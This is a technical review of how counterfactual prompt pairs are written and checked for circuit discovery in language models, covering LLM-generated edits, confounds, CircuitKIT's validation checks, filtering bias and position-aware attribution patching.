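Research on counterfactual text, which is older than its use in circuit analysis, calls an edit valid if it changes the model's answer and minimal if no smaller edit would have done so. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, write the goal as

$$\min_{c}\ \text{dist}(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) = y'$$

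where $x$ is the original text, $c$ the edited one, $f$ the model and $y'$ the new answer. They cite a project in which people needed four to five minutes to edit and check one text, at a cost of about $0.80, which explains the interest in automating the work.

It is easy to test whether an edit is valid, but usually impossible to test whether it is minimal, because nobody can list every possible edit of a text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using inputs with only a few possible values. In one of its three tasks, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 possible combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could get a prediction for each one and find the combination closest to the original that changes the answer.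 The other two tasks concern house prices and heart disease. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

After each prediction, the model had to edit the input so that its own answer would be the opposite. Mayne and colleagues then gave it the edited input in a fresh conversation to check whether the answer changed. They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The excess distance is the size of the edit minus the size of the smallest edit that would have worked. Suppose the input gives a person's age and education, and ages span 79 years. If the model changes the age from 30 to 50 when 34 would have been enough, and leaves education the same, its edit has size (20/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.13. The smallest edit has size (4/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.03,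 so the excess distance is about 0.10.

| Result | Asked for any edit that changes the answer | Asked for the smallest such edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits, income task, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Valid edits, o3 | 100% | around 40% |
| Mean excess distance of o3's valid edits (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Exactly minimal edits, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

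The models often made crude edits when they weren't asked for small ones. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 gave every feature its highest possible value in 46% of cases. When asked for small edits, the models usually made edits too small to change their answer. Rewording the request in twenty ways made little difference for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The most likely cause of these failures is that the models don't predict their own answers. In the 30 reasoning traces Mayne and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to, and instructing it to do so raised the share of its edits that were valid only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions don't explain the failures, since 91.4% of Llama's failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Nor does poor arithmetic, at least for o3, which always identified the closest of four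 inputs. Newer models may do better, although general ability showed no clear relationship with success among the seven models tested.

A generator that writes pairs for circuit analysis has a different job, because it doesn't have to change its own answer. In the sentence about Mary and John, a simple rule determines the right answer, and the generator only has to apply it. The researcher can then run the target model to check whether it gives that answer. The results of Mayne and colleagues matter more for behaviours without such a rule, such as how polite a request must be before the model agrees to it, because the generator would have to guess where the target model changes its answer.

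Invalid small edits can be filtered out by running the target model on each one. At a validity of 36%, this takes only about three edits for each usable one. Mayne and colleagues point out that small edits sometimes succeed because the original input was already close to the decision boundary. Filtering therefore biases the sample towards pairs where the target model only slightly prefers one answer to the other. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is then small, which makes the normalised effect unstable.

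### Editing prompts to explain behaviour: CHIVE

A more recent system combines editing with testing on a large scale. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe CHIVE, which they developed at Anthropic to find surprising behaviour in language models and explain it by editing prompts. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
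2. A screening model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 out of 5 and occur in at least 30% of the responses. For each, it writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
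4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, but "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. The renaming is close to an ideal minimal edit because it doesn't change what the code does.

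Karvonen and colleagues took several precautions against misleading edits. They keep the yes/no question the same throughout an investigation, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation. They count an edit as effective only if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it moves by at most 15. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so these margins are sensible. A separate model, which isn't shown the result, describes what each edit changed and flags edits that changed more than one thing. Another agent then redoes the edit from a description of its purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", to see whether the effect returns.

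For Gemma, 1,637 claims about the effect of an edit reached the last two checks. The repeat experiment removed 204 of them, and the check for multiple changes removed another 139, or about one in ten of the rest. So even a strong model makes confounded edits fairly often. The share among all its edits is probably higher, since the judge had already rejected the weaker investigations. Repeating an edit in new words is a useful test for patching pairs too, because an accidental feature of one wording is unlikely to recur in another, though it won't catch side effects that occur every time.

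Karvonen and colleagues mainly used these edits to test three tools that turn a model's activations into readable descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour, with or without one of the tools, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The test excluded activation patching because it would come too close to running the experiment itself, so we can learn little about circuits from the result. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits. Two small models trained on data about their own behaviour did no better than models trained on the same data about another model, so the target model has no obvious advantage in writing its own pairs.

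CHIVE explains behaviour in terms of the prompt and does not look for circuits. A researcher could use its edits as a starting point for patching, but would still have to align the tokens and measure the effect at one position instead of as a rate over whole responses. Some newer agents do both the editing and the patching. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues warn that it is often hard to design a counterfactual that isolates the suspected cause.

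### How a confounded edit misleads patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model works out whether a shop is open. The clean prompt is "The nice shop opens at nine. At ten, the shop is", and the answer is "open". Changing "nine" to "noon" makes the answer "closed" and alters nothing else. But a generator with instructions to make the shop closed at ten might write "The grim shop opens at noon. At ten, the shop is". The sentence is still the same length, yet its tone has changed, and "grim" is a rarer word than "nice". (A looser rewrite such as "Sadly, the shop stays shut until noon" would change the length as well, which ordinary code can at least detect.)

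Imagine that only two heads affect the answer. Head T compares the times, and its activation $t$ is 1 if the shop has opened and −1 if it hasn't. Head S responds to tone, and its activation $s$ is 1 after "nice" and −1 after "grim". Let the logit of "open" minus the logit of "closed" be $2t + s$, which is 3 for the clean prompt. The gradient is therefore 2 for T and 1 for S, which gives the following attribution scores.

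| Corrupted prompt begins | Logit difference | Score of T | Score of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nice shop opens at noon | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| The grim shop opens at noon | −3 | −4 | −2 |

With the second pair, S accounts for a third of the total effect and will probably end up in the circuit. The score is correct, because tone does influence this model's answer, but treating S as part of the mechanism that handles opening times is a mistake.

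The usual checks make the problem worse. The confounded edit changes the logit difference by 6 instead of 4, so anyone who selects pairs for a large effect will prefer it. Adding S to the circuit also raises faithfulness. If the circuit contains only T, and S takes its value from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference is 2 − 1 = 1 and faithfulness is (1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) ≈ 0.67. With S included, faithfulness is 1.

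Random side effects are less serious than consistent ones. If some edits make the shop grimmer and others make it nicer, the scores of S have opposite signs and tend to cancel when the researcher averages them. If the generator nearly always makes closed shops gloomy, the average is biased, and adding more pairs reduces the noise but not the bias.

Language models have consistent stylistic habits when they write these edits. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write new continuations for sentences from newspapers and other texts, and found that it seldom used rare words and tended to write simple sentences. For example, where a sentence about the drug trade in Colombia had originally continued with raids on luxurious homes and the seizure of communications equipment, the model wrote only a general remark about national security and social stability. Some of this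 was intentional, because Miao and Kan had asked for continuations that were easy to understand.

Their design keeps the difference in style out of the comparison. Both prompts give the target model the same two continuations, the original and the generated one, and only the connecting word before the gap changes, for instance from "so" to "but". The generated text is present in both runs, so it has little effect on the patching results. This seems a good general precaution for tasks that allow it.

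### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a different remedy, which they developed for reward models. These models score texts, and developers use the scores to train language models. Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how much a single property, such as positive sentiment, affects the score. They had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change only that property, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. Comparing the scores of the original and the rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

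RATE asks for a second rewrite that restores the property, and compares the two rewrites with each other. For a text $y$ that has the property, the estimated effect is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is the rewrite without the property, and the outer $\text{Re}(\cdot, 1)$ puts it back. Both texts in the comparison have now been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos.

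To test RATE, Reber and colleagues chose a property that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that do. One such review had a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite, which did not start with a vowel, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer of 0. Across the whole data set, the error of the simple comparison grew with the number of typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite.

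The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the property's effect without interacting with it.

Part of this applies to patching. If people wrote the clean prompts, a researcher can use the first and second rewrites as the pair, so that both prompts share the generator's spelling and style. This removes the contrast between human and machine writing without anyone having to list the differences. However, the resulting circuit describes how the target model handles machine-written prompts, and the model may use a different circuit for the originals.

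It would not have helped in the shop example, because a generator that writes "grim" when it changes the shop to closed and "nice" when it changes the shop back to open violates the assumption about direction. The first and second rewrites then differ in tone just as the original pair did, so S gets the same score of −2.

Alignment is another obstacle. The first rewrite of the review begins "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and the second begins "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", so every later word is two places further along in the second. This matters for patching, though not for a reward model, which returns one number per text. The assumption that effects add up is also less likely to hold inside a network, because the unintended change can alter the gradient at a component as well as its activation, and then its influence doesn't cancel. Even where the assumptions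 hold, RATE removes the error only on average, so when a circuit search ranks thousands of connections, some will score highly by chance.

A control pair is more practical when the researcher already suspects a particular confound. Patching between "The nice shop opens at nine" and "The grim shop opens at nine" gives S a score of −2 and T a score of 0, which shows that S responds to tone. Pomerants and colleagues used a similar control with proteins, corrupting an unrelated segment for comparison.

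### Comparing human-written and model-written pairs

The most direct way to judge model-written pairs would be to run one discovery method on them and on human-written pairs for the same task, then compare the circuits. No published study appears to have done this.

Miao and Kan come closest to comparing the circuits found with handwritten and model-written examples. Their data set has 27,754 pairs, and one author checked a random sample of 40 and found all of them valid. The first author also wrote 65 continuations by hand, and tests on these showed similar trends. Miao and Kan call this comparison indicative and don't report a separate circuit search on the handwritten examples. Such a search would have been small, since they use 32 examples to find the circuit for a single type of relation between sentences. Haklay and colleagues did run the same search with human and model-written input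 and found circuits of similar faithfulness, but the input was labels for the parts of existing prompts, not the prompts themselves.

A study from a neighbouring field suggests that the source of the edits can affect results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanation of its answer to one question helps a judge predict its answer to an altered version. They kept the explanations fixed and varied how they altered the questions. Language models wrote some versions with few constraints, while others followed set patterns, such as replacing a key term with a related word from a dictionary database, or "all" with "some". Explanations generally helped, but the size of the benefit depended on the type of edit and the strength of the judge. With the weaker of two judge models, dictionary replacements showed the largest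 benefit in four of six settings. With the stronger one, changing words like "all" was among the edits that showed the most benefit. Results also tended to be more stable for the patterned edits than for the free ones. The study involved no patching, but circuit scores also depend on how the prompts are made. Méloux and colleagues treat a component's score as a random variable that depends on how the corrupted prompt is produced, so using a different person or model to write the prompts may change the quantity that the search estimates.

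A proper comparison of circuits from human-written and model-written pairs would need a baseline, because circuits also change when the same writer supplies a new sample of pairs. Suppose two samples of human-written pairs give circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.6. An index of 0.58 between a human-written and a model-written sample would be unremarkable, while 0.3 would mean that the source of the pairs makes a difference. Both sets should start from the same clean prompts, because differences in topic or sentence pattern could also lower the index.

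## Automatic corruption and pair checking in CircuitKIT

Ordinary language software can write the second prompt of a pair without a generator model, by finding a name or a verb in the first prompt and replacing it. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that does this for a user's own data and can then check whether the pairs are suitable for a circuit search. Most of the checks don't depend on who wrote the pairs, so they could also be used on pairs written by a language model.

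The user supplies a table, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and a template that specifies where each column goes. If the table has a column of corrupted prompts, CircuitKIT uses those. Otherwise, the user can pick a rule that generates the corrupted prompts.

### Rules that make the corrupted prompt

CircuitKIT has ten such rules. Users can select five of them in a settings file and reach the others through code. Three of the five should change the right answer:

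- An entity swap finds a named person or place and replaces it with another of the same type.
- A token swap replaces a content word with another single-token word of the same part of speech.
- A role swap parses the sentence and exchanges the one who acts with the one acted upon, so that "The dog chased the cat" becomes "The cat chased the dog".

Seth and colleagues recommend entity swaps for factual questions, token swaps for classification tasks such as judging sentiment, and role swaps for tasks where the answer depends on who did what to whom.

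These rules take almost no compute to run, and they don't drift in style as a generator model does. But they work on grammar, while the right answer usually depends on meaning. In "The film was great", a token swap could replace "great" with "terrible" or "long". Both are adjectives, but only "terrible" clearly turns the review negative. An entity swap can turn "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Japan is", but the rule doesn't supply the new answer, Tokyo. It could even produce "The capital of Chicago is", because spaCy, the library CircuitKIT uses to find names, has one label for countries, cities and states. A generator model is much less likely to make such mistakes.

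The other two rules don't change the answer. A paraphrase rewords the sentence, and a distractor adds an irrelevant one. Both are meant for testing a finished circuit, which should work as well on a harmless rewording as on the original. They don't work for finding a circuit, which requires two prompts with different answers. A distractor also makes the prompt longer, so the two prompts would rarely line up. If someone uses either rule for discovery by mistake, CircuitKIT logs a warning or, in its stricter mode, stops with an error.

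Each rule needs a suitable name, word or clause to work on. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may have nothing to change in safety-related prompts or prompts for chat models, and they advise users to supply their own corrupted prompts in those cases. They have not yet shown that automatic pairs carry a useful signal on data sets such as TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The rules are therefore weakest on behaviours without established templates, where researchers would most want help.

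### The checks in order

CircuitKIT can load a data set directly from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data, and grade it before spending any computing time on a search. Seth and colleagues speak of eight core checks and name seven:

1. **Token alignment:** the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens.
2. **Single-token answers:** each answer is one token in the target model's vocabulary.
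3. **Accuracy:** the target model already answers correctly often enough.
4. **Logit-difference signal:** the logit difference is large enough to give patching something to restore.
5. **Class balance:** no answer dominates. If 95% of the answers are "yes", a component that always favours "yes" will look as if it does the task.
6. **Uniqueness:** the pairs aren't copies of one another. Five hundred rows that repeat 20 pairs hold no more information than the 20.
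7. **Length contract:** each corruption rule declares in advance how it affects the length of a prompt, and the check confirms that the pairs agree with the declaration.

The program then rates the whole data set green if it passes, yellow if the search may be noisy, or red if the data are unsuitable. It also suggests fixes and lists the search methods that would work with the data. Seth and colleagues don't state the thresholds or test whether green data sets lead to better circuits than yellow ones. For now, a green rating means that a search can run properly, but it is little evidence that the circuit will be right.

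A verdict also holds for only one model, because tokenizers and abilities differ. For this reason, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which covers eight models, generates the prompts separately for each tokenizer. It also discards pairs of unequal length in two of its four tasks. Different models may therefore get different prompts, so a difference between two models' circuits could come partly from the data.

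### Dropping or padding misaligned pairs

By default, CircuitKIT drops a pair when its two prompts differ in length. The user can instead have it pad the question part of the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens, so that everything from a chosen marker onwards lines up in both prompts. The user can also have it keep the pair unchanged.

Suppose the clean prompt contains "twenty-five dollars" and the corrupted one "six dollars", and "twenty-five" is three tokens. Two padding tokens before the marker bring the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, back into line. But if the padding goes at the end of the question, the word "dollars" is still two places too early, and the padding itself is a new difference between the prompts. Padding also can't help when the corrupted prompt is the longer one. Seth and colleagues prefer dropping because it keeps such spurious differences out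 of the scores. It costs examples, however, and not a random selection of them. (Matching labelled spans instead of positions avoids both problems, but takes more preparation.)

### Four constructed pairs

In this constructed example, a generator model has to write pairs about which of two objects is cheaper. One of its clean prompts is "The lamp costs nine dollars and the plain chair costs six dollars. The cheaper one is the", and the right answer is "chair". Assume that every word and punctuation mark is one token, except "twenty-five", which is three, and "ottoman", which is two. The logit difference is the logit of "chair" minus the logit of the other object.

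| What the generator wrote | Tokens, clean and corrupted | Right answer | Logit difference | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "six" becomes "twenty-five" | 18 and 20 | chair, then lamp | not measured | Token alignment |
| "ottoman" replaces "lamp" in both prompts, and "six" becomes "twelve" | 19 and 19 | chair, then ottoman | not measured | Single-token answers |
| "six" becomes "seven" | 18 and 18 | chair both times | 3.0, then 2.8 | Logit-difference signal |
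| "six" becomes "twelve", and "plain" becomes "fancy" | 18 and 18 | chair, then lamp | 3.0, then −2.5 | None |

CircuitKIT grades whole data sets, so applying the checks to one pair at a time is a simplification. For example, all four clean prompts have the answer "chair", so a data set made only of these would fail the class-balance check. The example therefore assumes that the generator has also written pairs in which the lamp starts out cheaper.

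The "seven" pair shows why checking the model's output is worth the extra run. The text looks like a good minimal edit, and the model answers both prompts correctly, but the generator failed to raise the chair's price above the lamp's.

The pair with the fancy chair passes all seven checks because none of them tests which words changed. The generator raised the chair's price and added "fancy" to match, so a component that treats "fancy" as a sign of a high price will be wrongly credited with comparing two numbers. One of CircuitKIT's optional validators uses text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to measure how far an edit shifts a prompt's meaning. It probably wouldn't help, because it measures only the amount of change, and both changes here are small.

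A simple program could count the positions at which two prompts differ and flag any pair with more than one. That would catch the fancy chair, but it would also reject good pairs in tasks where several words have to change together. In Senthil Kumar's prompts for subject-verb agreement, the corruption changes the number of the main noun, every word that agrees with it, and a second noun placed in between to mislead the model. The count would also miss pairs in which the only changed word is a confound. It would be better to state which positions may change in each pair and flag changes anywhere else. A researcher using a template does this once, but with freely written prompts someone has to do it for every pair, or ask the generator to do it and then check its answers.

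### A circuit for refusing harmful requests

CircuitKIT includes a 334-row table of harmful requests, benign requests, and yes/no answers, which differs from the standard tasks. Seth and colleagues used it to look for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. In each pair, the clean prompt was a harmful request with the answer "No", and the corrupted prompt was a benign request with the answer "Yes". They computed the logit difference as the logit of "No" minus that of "Yes". Both prompts in each pair came from the table, so the study tests the pipeline and the alignment filter but not the corruption rules.

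The filter dropped 69 misaligned pairs and kept 265. A search using a refined version of attribution patching then kept 256 of the model's 364 heads and MLP layers. With everything outside this circuit set towards its value from the benign request, the model recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and benign requests. The logit difference was 1.71 times that of an equally large random selection of components.

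The second test gave the opposite impression. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the logit difference on harmful requests fell to −1.55, so the model now favoured "Yes". On the scale where benign requests score 0 and harmful requests score 1, this is −2.61.

The two results are compatible because the tests remove different things. Values from the benign request still contain whatever the two requests have in common, such as being in English and calling for a yes or a no. Zeroing removes this as well, and puts the rest of the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The circuit therefore seems to carry most of the difference between the two kinds of request, but to depend on the shared computation around it to turn this difference into a refusal. Seth and colleagues take the result as a warning that finding the components behind a safety behaviour doesn't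 guarantee that the behaviour will survive changes to the rest of the model. That seems right, although the size of the negative score may be largely due to the unnatural zeros. On Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, three versions of attribution patching all scored 1.00 on the first test, but 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 on the second.

More fundamentally, a harmful request and a benign one may not be able to form a minimal pair at all. The two halves of the table probably resemble each other in form, since they have the same number of tokens 79% of the time and unrelated requests would match much less often. But equal length doesn't make a pair minimal. In the invented pair "How do I break into houses?" and "How do I break into acting?", only one word differs, yet it changes the right response from refusal to help, the topic from buildings to careers, and the meaning of "break into". A head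 that responds to any of these changes will appear in the scores.

Averaging over many pairs won't cancel out topics associated with harm, such as weapons, drugs and break-ins, so the circuit could consist largely of components that respond to these topics, even when somebody asks about them for a good reason. The robustness tests don't rule this out, because the reworded prompts keep their topics. The circuit's score didn't change when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, and it changed by only 0.05 when they swapped roles.

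A control could separate the two. "How do I protect houses from burglars?" has much the same topic as the harmful request without the harm, so patching between it and a benign question about careers would show which components respond to the topic alone. One could object that harm is never independent of topic, and that a model that refuses because of the topic is still refusing. The broad contrast would then be fair, but the circuit should be described as one for dangerous-sounding topics until the control shows otherwise.

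### Searching without a corrupted prompt

CircuitKIT also offers two search methods for people who have only clean prompts, IBCircuit and CD-T.

IBCircuit trains a mask over the model's components. Each component gets an adjustable weight, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$$

The first term is small when the masked model still performs the task, and the second is small when the mask lets little through. The numbers α and β set the balance between accuracy and circuit size. Components that aren't needed for the task end up with low weights. By default, training takes 1,000 passes through the data.

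CD-T, a form of contextual decomposition, requires no training or gradients. It splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, carries the two parts separately through each layer, and scores a component by how much of the relevant part it contributes to the prediction. CircuitKIT's version approximates some of the steps in newer models.

Seth and colleagues ran both on GPT-2 small with sentences about indirect objects, and compared the 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

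| Method | Corrupted prompt needed for the search | Score with corrupted values outside the circuit | Score with zeros outside the circuit | Published heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Yes | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| IBCircuit | No | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | No | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T found a circuit that works well on both tests, yet 12 of its top 15 components are MLP layers and none are among the published heads. This may be partly because the methods measure different things. Attribution patching finds components that help choose between "Mary" and "John". Without a second prompt, a component that helps the model produce any sensible English word also counts as useful. Including such components is reasonable if the aim is to keep a behaviour intact while removing other parts of the model, but it is a drawback if the aim is to learn how the model picks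 the name. The comparison rests on a single run, and the circuits were large, so high scores were not especially hard to reach.

On the refusal data, IBCircuit could use all 334 rows because it had no pairs to align. Its circuit, about 70% of the neurons, gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90, against 0.87 for the full model. But if the clean prompts were again the harmful requests, the correct answer was always "No", and a circuit that outputs "No" for every prompt would score just as well. Detecting this would require testing the circuit on the benign requests, which are the other half of the pairs. The usual faithfulness score also needs a corrupted prompt to define its zero point. Dropping the corrupted prompt from the search therefore saves less work than it seems to, because the researcher still needs one to test the result. Seth and colleagues did not compare the components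 that the two routes selected.

### What filtering leaves behind

One check removed a fifth of the pairs in the refusal study, but a stricter filter can remove nearly all the pairs in a dataset. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to find where in Llama-3.2-1B the choice of a recalled fact becomes fixed. He started with pairs that other researchers had generated for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, based on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. The set has 5,600 rows but only 1,866 unique pairs. Jacopin kept a pair only if the small model answered both prompts correctly, which left 89, about 5% of the unique pairs.

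Jacopin calls these the pairs "with maximum causal power", and they are the best pairs for patching. They are also limited to facts that a small model predicts correctly in both prompts, which are probably facts about famous people, large companies and the like. When Jacopin replaced the subject of the sentence with its counterpart from the other prompt, the prediction changed in 22.5% of cases in the first four layers and never in the last four. This result applies to well-known facts. The model may process facts it predicts less reliably in a different way, and the filter removed nearly all of those.

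Sometimes a filter of this kind would leave no prompts. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how models close brackets in a line of Python code. All seven models almost always got one or two closing brackets right, but all four sizes of GPT-2 scored 0% when the line needed four. They still used activation patching to look for a circuit for each number of brackets, so for four brackets in GPT-2 they almost certainly had to accept prompts that the model gets wrong.

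In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, Rai, Moran and colleagues ranked the attention heads by how reliably each one favours the right number of brackets, then strengthened the output of the top ten. Accuracy on four brackets rose from 0% to about 100%. The model already had heads that favoured the right answer, but less reliable components outweighed them. Keeping only the prompts the model answered correctly would have removed every prompt that could show this.

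Each check favours its own kind of example:

- Token alignment and single-token answers favour common words. Unusual names, and names from languages that the tokenizer splits into pieces, drop out.
- The accuracy check favours easy examples.
- The signal check favours edits with a large effect, including confounded ones.

The resulting shift is simple to calculate. If a share $p_k$ of the original pairs is of type $k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of these pass, then their share of the surviving pairs is

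$$q_k = \frac{p_k a_k}{\sum_j p_j a_j}$$

Suppose half of the pairs come from one template and half from another, and 90% of the first half pass but only 30% of the second. The surviving pairs are then split 75 to 25. If the model uses a different head for each template, this halves the second head's average score. This weighting is unintended, and it changes with every new tokenizer. Publishing each template's pass rate and the total number of surviving pairs would at least let readers see it.

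### Generating until enough pairs pass

When a program or a model can write new pairs on demand, a low pass rate matters less, because the researcher can discard the failures and ask for more. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* uses a loop of this kind, with an ordinary program as the writer:

1. The program generates a set of logic problems with worked solutions, and formats them as a prompt.
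2. It makes a corrupted copy by changing a fact, a rule or a step in the solution.
3. It keeps the pair only if both prompts have the same structure.
4. It repeats this until it has the $n$ pairs it needs, or has made $10n$ attempts.

In one of these problems, the model has established that B and R are true, and one rule is "If B then E". After writing B, the model should close its list of premises, because B is enough to derive E. In the corrupted copy, this rule requires a letter that was never established, and another rule is now "If B, R then E", so the model should add R to the list. The edit rewrites two rules to change one decision, so a check that allows only one changed word would have rejected this well-made pair.

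The program solves the problem itself, so its answer is always right. This is its main advantage over CircuitKIT's rules and a generator model, but it applies only to tasks that a program can solve.

After the loop, the researchers filter the pairs by the model's behaviour. They discard a pair if the clean and corrupted logit differences are less than 0.5 apart, so that the normalised effect doesn't have a tiny denominator. This is more lenient than Jacopin's filter. If the logit difference is −1 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the gap is 1 and the pair stays, although the model prefers the wrong token on the clean prompt. On a similar set of problems, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%, so requiring correct answers would have removed many more pairs. Without that requirement, the average may mix cases in which the mechanism works with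 cases in which it fails.

The limit of $10n$ attempts is enough if at least one attempt in ten passes. At the 5% survival rate in Jacopin's study, a request for 1,000 pairs would end after 10,000 attempts with fewer than 500 pairs. If a generator model writes the pairs, each attempt also costs money, so it makes sense to run the fast tokenizer checks first and the target model only on the pairs that pass.

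Retrying replaces rejected pairs with the kinds that pass most easily, so the final set has the intended number of pairs but is as skewed as if the rejected pairs had only been removed. Setting a quota for each template, and retrying within it, keeps the templates in their intended proportions, but examples that pass easily are still overrepresented within each template. A researcher can estimate the size of this effect by saving the rejected pairs, with the reason for each rejection, and comparing their names, topics and lengths with those of the pairs that passed.

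## Language-model-written schemas for prompts of unequal length

*CircuitKIT* drops or pads misaligned pairs, which handles unequal lengths within a pair, but well-aligned pairs can still differ in length from one another. Position 5 holds the first two digits of the start year in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" but "from" in "The Black Plague lasted from 1346 to 13". Averaging the scores at position 5 over both prompts would mix scores for those digits with scores for "from".

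Most automatic methods avoid the problem of unequal prompt lengths by adding up each connection's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues showed in early 2025 that this can distort the ranking of connections. They used a language model to label the parts of each prompt so that positions could be compared between prompts. The model did not write the prompts, which came from standard templates.

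### What adding up over positions hides

Haklay and colleagues illustrate the distortion with two small sets of scores. In each set, three connections compete for a place in the circuit.

| Set | Connection | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Cancellation | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cancellation | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
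| Overestimation | E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Overestimation | F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Connection A has by far the largest effect at both positions, but its effects sum to zero, so it ranks last. Connection D has the largest effect at a single position in its set, but it ranks below E and F, which have weaker effects at both positions.

The sums are valid estimates of the effect of patching a connection at every position at once, and for A the two effects would roughly cancel. But a circuit without A would leave out the two largest effects in the model.

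Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with two methods, one that allowed positive and negative scores to cancel across positions within a prompt and one that did not. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two methods, compared with 3.9% when the same method was applied to different subsets of the data. To study overestimation, they also compared ranking by the sum of scores over positions with ranking by the largest score at any position. The corresponding differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

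Cancellation looks milder in a later study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five Pythia models on copying a repeated sequence. Summing the scores over positions cancelled 7 to 13% of their total size. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a small overall loss can still change the ranking of a few important connections. The copying task also leaves less room for cancellation, since the clean and corrupted prompts differed at only five positions and 64 to 74% of the total was at the last one.

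*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, keeps positions separate while building the circuit, then sums over them because the full graph is too unwieldy to read. It stores each feature with a map of where that feature was active.

### Scoring connections between positions

Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats each component at each position as a separate node. Ordinary attribution patching can score connections between components at the same position, but PEAP must also score the connections through which attention heads carry information from one position to another.

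An attention head at a given position computes a query and compares it with a key at that position and each earlier one. The comparison determines how much attention each position gets, and the head's output is an average of the positions' values, weighted by attention. PEAP replaces a single query, key or value with its corrupted version, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient:

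$$\text{score} = (z^{*} - z) \cdot \nabla_z M$$

where $z$ is the head's output in the clean run, $z^{*}$ is its output after the replacement, and $M$ is the metric. For example, suppose a head at the last word gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention. The value at "Mary" is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.5. Replacing the value changes the output by 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8, so the connection from "Mary" to the last word scores −0.9.

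Because PEAP recomputes the attention weights instead of estimating them from a gradient, it should avoid the errors that Kramár and colleagues traced to saturated attention. But treating positions separately makes the graph much larger. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections when positions are ignored, and an average of about 590,000 for an indirect-object prompt when they are separated. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the number is about 26 million.

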